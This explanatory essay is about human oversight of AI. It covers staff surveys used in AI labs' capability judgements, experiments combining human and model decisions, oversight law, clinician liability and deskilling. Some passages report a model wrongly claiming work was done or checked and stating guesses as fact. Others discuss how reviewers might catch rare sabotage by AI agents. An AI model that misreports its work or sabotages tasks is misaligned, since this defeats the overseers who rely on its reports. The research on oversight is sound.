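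Records of what people did with AI are also open to interpretation. METR (2026) analysed the transcripts of seven of its technical staff and estimated that AI cut the time for AI-assisted tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but treated this as a soft upper bound on the true gain in productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that AI coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with this inference, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

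### Staff opinion in place of benchmarks

Anthropic now relies heavily on such impressions to decide whether its models are dangerous. Its safety policy required extra precautions for any model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Such a model might greatly speed up AI development. Anthropic used to rule out that ability with benchmarks, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had reached the top of most of them.

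In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic (2026) based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted those last five again and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

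In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi was alarmed that Anthropic had relied on an employee survey to go ahead once its formal tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though he thought other companies' systems were worse. Anthropic had partly anticipated this objection by admitting that the verdict was less certain than for any previous model. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

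METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey because its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The 16 such answers could therefore mean that everyone put the risk at 1% or that everyone put it at 45%. The survey also presented its purpose as ruling the threshold out. METR thought that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even without pressure, this procedure can correct mistakes in only one direction, because nobody would have found out if one of the other 11 had misread the question.

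METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question when Anthropic followed up, so the accurate result was 15 of 16, with one unclear. It expected Anthropic to correct this. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The staff may have been right, but their survey provided little evidence for their view.

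In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic did not follow up, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. It now based its verdict mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched them work with the model. Anthropic came close to calling this judgement a gut feeling, describing it as informed but "inherently difficult" to make legible to others.

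Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it is unclear what this estimate means and whether Anthropic endorses it. Taken literally, it would mean that every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. In the system card, Anthropic argued that research also depends on computing power, so a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress. METR's survey suggests that some staff may have reported how much faster they worked rather than how much more they achieved.

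In June 2026, Anthropic still gave its staff's daily experience as the main reason for thinking that Claude Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers, but it had begun to count the model's failures. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 and wrongly reported work as done or checked in 16. Publishing these counts lets others dispute part of the staff's impression. The counts would be more informative beside the same counts for human researchers, who also guess and sometimes forget to test their work. Anthropic used Claude to find the failures, so the counts depend partly on a model's judgement.

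Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, still places the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. METR's testing was consistent with this. That matters more than another staff survey would, because METR's testers do not work for Anthropic.

### Do staff find out whether they were right?

Anthropic's engineers get fast feedback on small questions. They see within minutes or hours whether the model's code runs, and many of its mistakes show up soon afterwards. These conditions are close to those Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition, so an engineer's sense of which tasks to trust the model with may well be good.

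In the survey, they instead had to judge whether a model could replace a colleague within three months, which meant imagining tools that nobody had built and predicting how well the model would use them. METR is especially sceptical of such predictions from people who have spent little time with the model. Unless someone builds the tools and tries the replacement, those who answered "unlikely" never learn whether they were wrong. Productivity estimates have a similar problem, because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without AI.

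The models also change faster than people can learn about them. Anthropic published these four system cards within seven months. Staff who learn where one model fails may look for the same failures in the next, like the reader who kept looking for informality when o1-pro arrived.

Anthropic could get more feedback from its surveys by asking for a percentage, as METR recommends, and scoring the answers after the three months. It has already checked larger claims in a similar way. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff reported that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had only carried out a person's idea reliably. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on the positive claims, so it would not have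 found contributions that staff had overlooked.

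## How to combine a person's judgement with a model's output

When an overseer has information that a model lacks, someone has to decide how much weight to give it. The overseer usually does this by looking at the model's answer and then accepting or changing it. Researchers have tested this arrangement far more often than any other.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and people did with the AI. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

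Results from different tasks can be compared using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with an AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI would outperform about 74% of people without one. But the combination did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23.

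People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but people still did much better with the AI than without it (g = 0.74). Seeing the AI's answers therefore closed a little over half the gap between people's own performance and the AI's.

In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI's help. On the birds, their accuracy rose from 81% to 90%. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People achieved most of the possible gain on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better by copying the AI. Vaccaro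 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

Results varied widely around the average of −0.23, and about 98% of that variation reflected real differences between experiments, not chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular hospital or company. The comparison is also slightly harsh on the combination of person and model, because researchers pick the better of the two after seeing the scores, while an organisation has to choose in advance.

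Most of the systems also predate today's models, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same problem with generative AI. Before that, the problem might have seemed to be fading, because the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear gain or loss (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). *AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the agents may have made mistakes that the small human checks missed. Still, the earlier results suggest that this shortfall will become more common as models improve, since people working with AI fell short mainly where the AI was the stronger partner.

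The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro says it is sometimes best to leave a task entirely to people or entirely to AI.

### Overruling an accurate lie detector

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how people can lose the benefit of a good model by overriding it. The researchers asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, on a scale from a certain lie to a certain truth. The researchers made the verdicts right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group how accurate its AI was.

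In the first group, the AI's verdicts had an AUC of 0.90, but the participants' ratings after seeing them had an AUC of 0.76. In the second group, the participants scored 0.57, which was not clearly better than the AI's 0.54.

Earlier research had found that people detect lies about as well as chance, so the participants' overrides probably added little useful information. On a 100-point scale, participants with the accurate AI moved its accusations of lying an average of 17 points towards honesty, but moved its verdicts of honesty only 3 points towards lying. They made the largest changes to its most confident accusations.

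Part of this can be explained without faulting the participants. Anyone who prefers moderate ratings will end up far from an extreme verdict. The researchers also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so hesitant verdicts were right as often as confident ones, and participants who sensibly gave hesitant verdicts less weight lost accuracy. But neither point explains why participants resisted accusations so much more than verdicts of honesty. They may have been reluctant to call someone a liar, which is reasonable in real life, although in this study they only had to guess.

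Explaining an AI's answer does not reliably help people decide when to override it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about strangers' incomes or students' results. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI more often, but the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so their accuracy did not improve. With or without explanations, fewer than a third of participants beat the AI.

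Feedback on outcomes may matter more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. When people received both explanations and feedback on outcomes, the combination tended to do better than either the person or the model alone. With explanations but no feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two. In Marusich's study, explanations did not help even though participants learned the right answer after every case, but 20 cases and a few practice rounds may have been too few to learn from.

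### New information and the cost of misweighing it

Amin and colleagues separate two quantities that determine whether seeing an AI's answer helps a person:

person's error alone − person's error with the AI = value of the AI's new information − cost of misweighing it

The cost is zero for someone who combines the AI's answer perfectly with what they already know.

Two pieces of information can be much more useful together than either is alone. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of ill people and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability that a person is ill to 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI use separate evidence, two flags raise it to 83.1%, which may justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone. But if both are reacting to the same spot on a scan, the probability stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the flags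 as separate evidence will wrongly believe it is 83.1%.

Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They calculate how seeing the AI's answer affects a person who ignores this overlap, as the radiologists did. The answer always makes this person more accurate if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI's answer makes them less accurate if the overlap is above one half.

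The overlap also limits how long the person remains useful as AI improves. Suppose the person's own evidence is as precise as their prior knowledge from the base rate. With an overlap of one quarter, the person and the AI together do better than either alone until the AI's evidence is about 2.6 times as precise as the person's, after which the AI does better alone. With an overlap of two thirds, the combination is best only if the AI's evidence is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as the person's, and with an overlap above three quarters it is never best. These limits arise entirely because the person misweighs the evidence, since someone who combined it perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone.

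A fixed rule for combining a person's judgement with a model's output can reduce the errors caused by giving either one too much weight, but it cannot add information the person lacks.

### Judging separately and breaking ties

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two arrangements. In the usual one, the AI gives its answer, the person sees it, and the person decides. The alternative, called the hybrid confirmation tree, keeps the judgements independent:

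1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers used ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points.

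The two arrangements differ mainly in how they settle disagreements. In an average 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21, and the reverse was true in about 13. The averages that Berger and colleagues report imply these numbers of correct final decisions:

| How the disagreement ends | AI right, person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, person right (13 cases) | Total correct |
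|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's answer and decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who saw the AI's answer mostly kept their own, whether or not it was right. The tiebreakers accepted many more of the AI's correct answers but caught fewer of its mistakes. On average, the tree did no better than copying the AI, although it did better in some data sets. Its other advantage is that a person approves every decision.

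The tree needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, which is still less human work than a vote without an AI. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), found that the tree needed 28–44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote and was up to ten percentage points more accurate. An organisation can also reserve its best people for the disputed cases. When a top performer broke the ties, decisions that began with a weak performer were 17 percentage points more accurate than that performer's decisions with AI advice.

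Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by recombining answers that people had already given. A real tiebreaker would know the case was in dispute, which might change their answer. The tree also needs people who have some skill at the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all about fake hotel reviews, which people alone judged correctly only 51% of the time.

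If the person and the model both give numbers, an organisation can average them instead, as Blattberg and Hoch did with managers' sales forecasts.

### Using the person when the AI is unsure

Another way to combine separate judgements is to use the person's answer only where the AI has low confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI checked facts, and a majority vote of people replaced its answer whenever its confidence was 62% or less. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

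This success has been hard to repeat in later studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not help identify these questions.

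In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested similar rules on 3,957 items from tasks that overseers of AI might face, such as detecting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe. On 12.7% of the items, the majority answer of three online workers was right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the model alone. The rules achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and model, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the workers or the model alone, whichever did better.

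The two models' errors were more like each other than like the workers' errors. A perfect choice between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's answers would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 78–79% for a perfect choice between either model's answers and the workers'. Ordinary people may therefore give a better second opinion than another model, if someone can work out when to believe them.

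People judged less independently when an AI helped them. Workers who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, were right on 20.6% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 36.7% without that help. They also recognised 81% of unsafe plans, compared with 90%. Shi and colleagues did not randomise this comparison, so other differences may have contributed. They suggest asking for the person's judgement first, or showing people the evidence an AI has found without its verdict.

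### Asking about cases the model cannot tell apart

Confidence rules try to guess when the AI is wrong. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for cases that seem the same to the AI and check whether a person can tell them apart. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the class of models that the organisation could realistically use.
2. Sort past cases into groups within which none of these models can predict the outcome any further.
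3. In each group, fit a line that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement.
4. For a new case, find its group, ask the person, and read the prediction off that group's line.

The second step has an exact definition. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero if they show no such tendency. Cases form a group if, among them, the covariance between the outcome and the predictions of every model in the class is at most a small number, α. The line in the third step is a simple regression:

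prediction = a + b × person's judgement

Each group has its own a and b, so the method can rely on a person in one group and ignore them in another. Alur and colleagues prove that, in every group:

line's error ≤ any model's error − 4 × (covariance of judgement and outcome)² + 2α

Error here means mean squared error, and "any model" means any model in the chosen class. If the person's judgement is unrelated to the outcome in some group, b is zero and the judgement has no effect on the prediction for that group. If the two are related and α is small enough, the line has a lower error than every model in the class, even if the person is less accurate than the models overall.

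This form of the guarantee assumes that the organisation knows the right groups and lines. If a group has few cases, the organisation may estimate them badly. A better model from outside the class might also find the pattern that the person sees.

### Collapsed lungs on 500 X-rays

Alur and colleagues tried the idea on 500 chest X-rays, which eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the right answer. Overall, the three radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms.

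All eight algorithms flagged a collapsed lung in 148 of the patients, so their yes-or-no answers could not be used to distinguish between these patients. The published percentages imply that 106 of them had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. Using this radiologist's answers for these patients instead of the algorithms' would therefore have corrected 18 errors and introduced 17.

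The radiologist's answers still added information. Of the patients the radiologist thought had a collapsed lung, 79% did, compared with 49% of those the radiologist cleared. The algorithms alone put both groups together, with a risk of 72%. Alur and colleagues used the radiologists' raw answers in this test, without fitting a line, so the full method might have made better use of them.

The test may make the radiologists look better informed than they were, because the right answers came from other radiologists, who may share their habits. It also ignored the algorithms' underlying probabilities, which might have distinguished some of the 148 patients from others. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information, and any advantage came from reading the images differently.

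A second test applied a much larger class of models to photographs of groups that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle. The model predicted 72% of the groups' results correctly, compared with 67% for the best set of human judges. But among groups that the model rated alike, people's guesses still helped predict which had escaped.

### A recorded flag for the 1,000 patients

The risk score in the earlier example gives all 1,000 patients a 10% chance of illness, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the doctor who talks to patients records whether to flag each one before seeing the score. Based on past outcomes, a is 4.7% and b is 35.3 percentage points, so the predicted chance of illness is 4.7% without a flag and 40% with one.

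The covariance between flag and illness is the share of patients with both, minus the share expected by chance, or 0.06 − 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.045. The squared error is therefore guaranteed to fall by at least 0.008, and it actually falls by about 0.016, from 0.090 to 0.074. For the doctor who draws names at random, the covariance is zero, so b is zero and every patient's estimated risk stays at 10%.

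The hospital decides in advance how high the risk must be for treatment. The doctor supplies information but does not make the final decision. Suppose 40% of flagged patients have turned out to be ill. If the threshold is 20%, the hospital treats patients who are flagged. If the threshold is 50%, a flag might lead to another test but not to treatment.

Patients with a different score need their own line. If the flag's likelihood ratio were still 6, a flag would raise a 2% risk to only 11%, below the 20% threshold for treatment. The hospital should check that ratio against outcomes, because a doctor may be good at judging one kind of patient and not another.

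A flag is most useful for patients near the threshold, where it can change the decision. The emergency doctors who passed ExpertTest seem to have known something about these patients that their scores didn't capture. In the same hospital data, Alur and colleagues found that the doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes among patients with identical Glasgow-Blatchford scores, including scores just above and below the guideline threshold for admission.

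### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | Judgement recorded before the AI's answer? | Past outcomes? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees the answer and decides | Not required | Only to check whether overrides help | A person who can tell when the AI is wrong |
| Independent judgements with a tiebreaker | Yes | Only to check the results | A second person, and some skill at the task |
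| Judgement weighted within groups | Preferably | Yes, for many cases in each group | Stable conditions |

Stable conditions are hard to maintain. A new model may need new groups, and the lines can become outdated if the patients change or the doctor starts flagging more freely. Alur and colleagues' method also assumes that predictions do not affect outcomes. This is reasonable when the prediction is about whether a lung has already collapsed, but not when a flag leads to treatment. As with the CONCERN score, successful treatment would make a correct warning look like a false alarm, and the next line fitted would give the doctor too little weight.

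### Failures with no track record

The method that depends on past outcomes works worst for rare failures. Suppose that one in 10,000 actions by an AI agent is an attempt at sabotage. A record of 20,000 actions will contain about two attempts, far too few to show whether a reviewer's unease predicts them. A new kind of failure will have no examples in the record. The line fitted to past outcomes may then give the reviewer's unease no weight, because unease never helped to predict ordinary errors.

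The tree can work without past outcomes, but it corrects an AI's mistake only if two people notice the mistake independently. In Berger's data, when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who saw the AI's advice, and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a new failure that the AI misses, the tree will correct it 9% of the time. A single reviewer who sees the AI's answer will correct it 24% of the time, if they stick to a correct view 80% of the time, as people did in those data.

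A better rule for these failures is to let either reviewer's alarm trigger an investigation, whatever the AI answers. Two independent reviewers would then catch the failure 51% of the time. If each also raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary cases, the organisation would have to investigate nearly 10% of those cases. That may be acceptable if an investigation is quick, like the finger-prick test for feverish children, but not if each one delays a product for weeks.

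Organisations can also build a track record for reviewers by giving them cases with known answers, as Shi and colleagues did with examples of deception and sabotage by AI. This would show which reviewers notice such failures and how often they raise false alarms. But the examples have to resemble real failures, and nobody can be sure that they do if that kind of failure has not happened yet.

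## What oversight laws and workplaces ask of human judgement

Most rules on AI require only that a person can step in. Few require that person to have a record of catching the system's mistakes. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a person's ability to step in as the default safeguard in American government, from the White House's National Policy Framework for AI to state bills that require human review. The European Union's AI Act gives more detail on what an overseer should be able to do.

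### Article 14

Article 14 of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are on a list in Annex III, which includes uses such as hiring and policing, and others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

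- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider could probably meet much of it with good documentation, a warning about automation bias and an override button, without anyone checking whether overrides help. The warning may have little effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy, though the training may have helped somewhat.

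The rule for identifying people remotely, for example by their faces, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if the same resemblance misleads both people. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

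Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not bind anyone yet. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates that law to July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

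### Forty-one oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require. An official who approves every output complies with a ban on fully automated decisions without exercising any judgement. Officials who do override an algorithm often make its decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did, and explaining the output does not reliably help them choose when to override. Green also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt. The agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch mistakes, and that person takes the blame when one gets through.

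The first argument is right that nobody should assume oversight works, but it is too strong if it means that oversight never works. A few bail judges did better than the algorithm, and children had fewer injuries when child-protection workers could see a risk score and depart from it. Green's proposed remedy allows for both possibilities, because an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would also have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

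### Reasons other than accuracy

An overseer who never improves a prediction may still be needed for other reasons, and Green takes discretion and due process seriously. People affected by a decision may want someone to answer for it, and they need a way to contest it. In the 2010s, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that treated discrepancies in people's records as fraud and could automatically issue findings against them. The state later found that most of the automatic findings it reviewed were wrong. Someone without expert intuition could have caught these errors, given the time to read the file, listen to the claimant and reverse the finding.

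An appeal also brings in private information, because claimants know facts about their own lives that the software never received. But a reviewer without the time or authority to change a decision provides neither accountability nor a real appeal.

Human overseers may also catch failures that nobody has thought to measure. The child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, for example, resisted wrong scores caused by a software fault. People are much less likely to notice that a model is mediocre across thousands of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it and found an AUC of only 0.63. Routine use had not revealed the problem. A doctor who sees a few septic patients a month could hardly tell such a model from a good one, so a hospital has to find such failures by testing the model on its own records.

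### When a doctor disagrees with the AI and gets sued

The power to override a model is of little use if people are afraid to use it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios article from November, reports on experiments with mock jurors led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and was being sued. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI. These are the results for a missed brain bleed:

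| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with it.

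Some extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning had evidence that a radiologist without an AI would not have. How much blame is reasonable depends on how often the warnings are right. Suppose 1% of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of scans without one. Only one flag in 12 is correct, so a good radiologist has to reject most of them, but a jury hears only about a flag that the radiologist was wrong to reject.

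*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) found a similar penalty for disagreement. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision had been. The table gives the average ratings from 1,202 American adults.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
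|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctor lost 0.42 points for going against the AI, whichever dose they gave, and 0.29 points for departing from standard care. Among 248 German physicians, who stood in for the medical experts that German courts appoint, the penalty for going against the AI was clear only when the doctor gave the nonstandard dose.

In both experiments, individuals read a short summary. They did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors. Few real cases exist yet to compare with the experiments.

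### How liability can suppress good overrides

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) explains why people may follow recommendations too closely. A bad outcome attracts more scrutiny when someone went against a recommendation, whereas a doctor who orders a needless test risks little more than an insurer's complaint.

Suppose a missed bleed does 50 times the harm of a needless follow-up. A radiologist who cares only about patients should clear a flagged scan when the risk of a bleed is below about 2%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem 200 times as bad as a needless follow-up, the radiologist will clear the scan only when the risk is below about 0.5%. Now take 100 flagged scans that the radiologist, using private information, correctly judges to have a 1% risk each. The radiologist who fears a lawsuit will follow up all of them,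 but patients would be better off if they were all cleared, because following them up means 99 needless follow-ups to find one bleed.

The same fear stops a colleague who also believes the risk is 1% but whose impressions have no predictive value. This benefits patients because about eight of that colleague's 100 flagged scans would show a bleed. If most overrides are based on impressions like these, liability could improve decisions on average. But the less sure doctors feel, the more liability deters them, and in the studies of mental health clinicians, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. The doctors who still override may therefore be the most confident rather than the best informed.

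Liability also mainly discourages radiologists from dismissing an AI's alarm, rather than from raising their own when the AI has found nothing. Bernstein expects more defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves.

The mock-jury studies measured how jurors react, so they don't show what doctors do. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a literature review, found very few studies of liability and reports that most physicians would rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if an AI disagreed. They may act differently with a lawsuit in mind. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists worried about their legal position if a tool flagged a patient as a suicide risk but talking to the patient gave them a different impression. Overseers are supposed to contribute this kind of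 private information.

### Protecting doctors who override

*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) describes how doctors might be liable both for relying on a tool's wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool. It proposes that hospitals protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation. But such overrides usually help the patient, so they seldom lead to lawsuits. The protection would make more difference if it also covered careful overrides that turned out to be wrong.

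Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. Such a law could make the problem worse if it protected doctors who followed a faulty AI but not those who overrode a correct one, because deferring to the AI would then be even safer for doctors.

Changing how radiologists work may help more. In a second mock-jury study by Bernstein's group, a radiologist again dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed the radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, but only 53% blamed one who had first read it without the AI. Reading first without the AI also gives the hospital an independent judgement, which it needs to combine the radiologist's judgement with the AI's properly or to find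 out what its radiologists add. But it takes extra time, which may cancel out much of what the hospital hoped to save by using AI.

### Do overseers keep their skills?

Overseers also need to stay able to do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that sometimes become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

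In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, comparing colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). If the patients in both periods were similar, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

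According to published criticisms summarised by Margondai and colleagues, the two groups of patients differed in characteristics that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one might expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still saw a drop in how often doctors found adenomas, but in reply to their critics they described the work as hypothesis-generating.

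A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, some before they had AI, some while they used it and some after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
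|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could still have fallen from 28% to about 23%. AI also had no clear effect on their detection rate while they were using it. They may have paid it little attention and so had little opportunity to come to depend on it.

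The two studies also differed in when they measured doctors' performance without AI. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors need their own skills whenever the system fails or misses something.

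Another concern is that trainees may never acquire the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies without it, but the study included only six endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials, calls trainees' later performance without AI the priority question for research.

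Overseers also do more than find polyps. Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened the ability to work out what had gone wrong and decide what to do next. Overseers of AI need these last two skills most. But Budzyń and colleagues cite a different aviation study in which manual skills did decline.

### Planted errors

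An organisation can test its overseers by adding cases with known errors to their normal work and counting how many they catch. Airport security has long done this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The automation bias experiments with radiologists used much the same method and revealed weaknesses that a count of overrides would not have shown.

The test also needs correct outputs that look surprising, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It needs enough cases to estimate the overseer's catch rate precisely. Someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors might have a true rate from 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50–70%.

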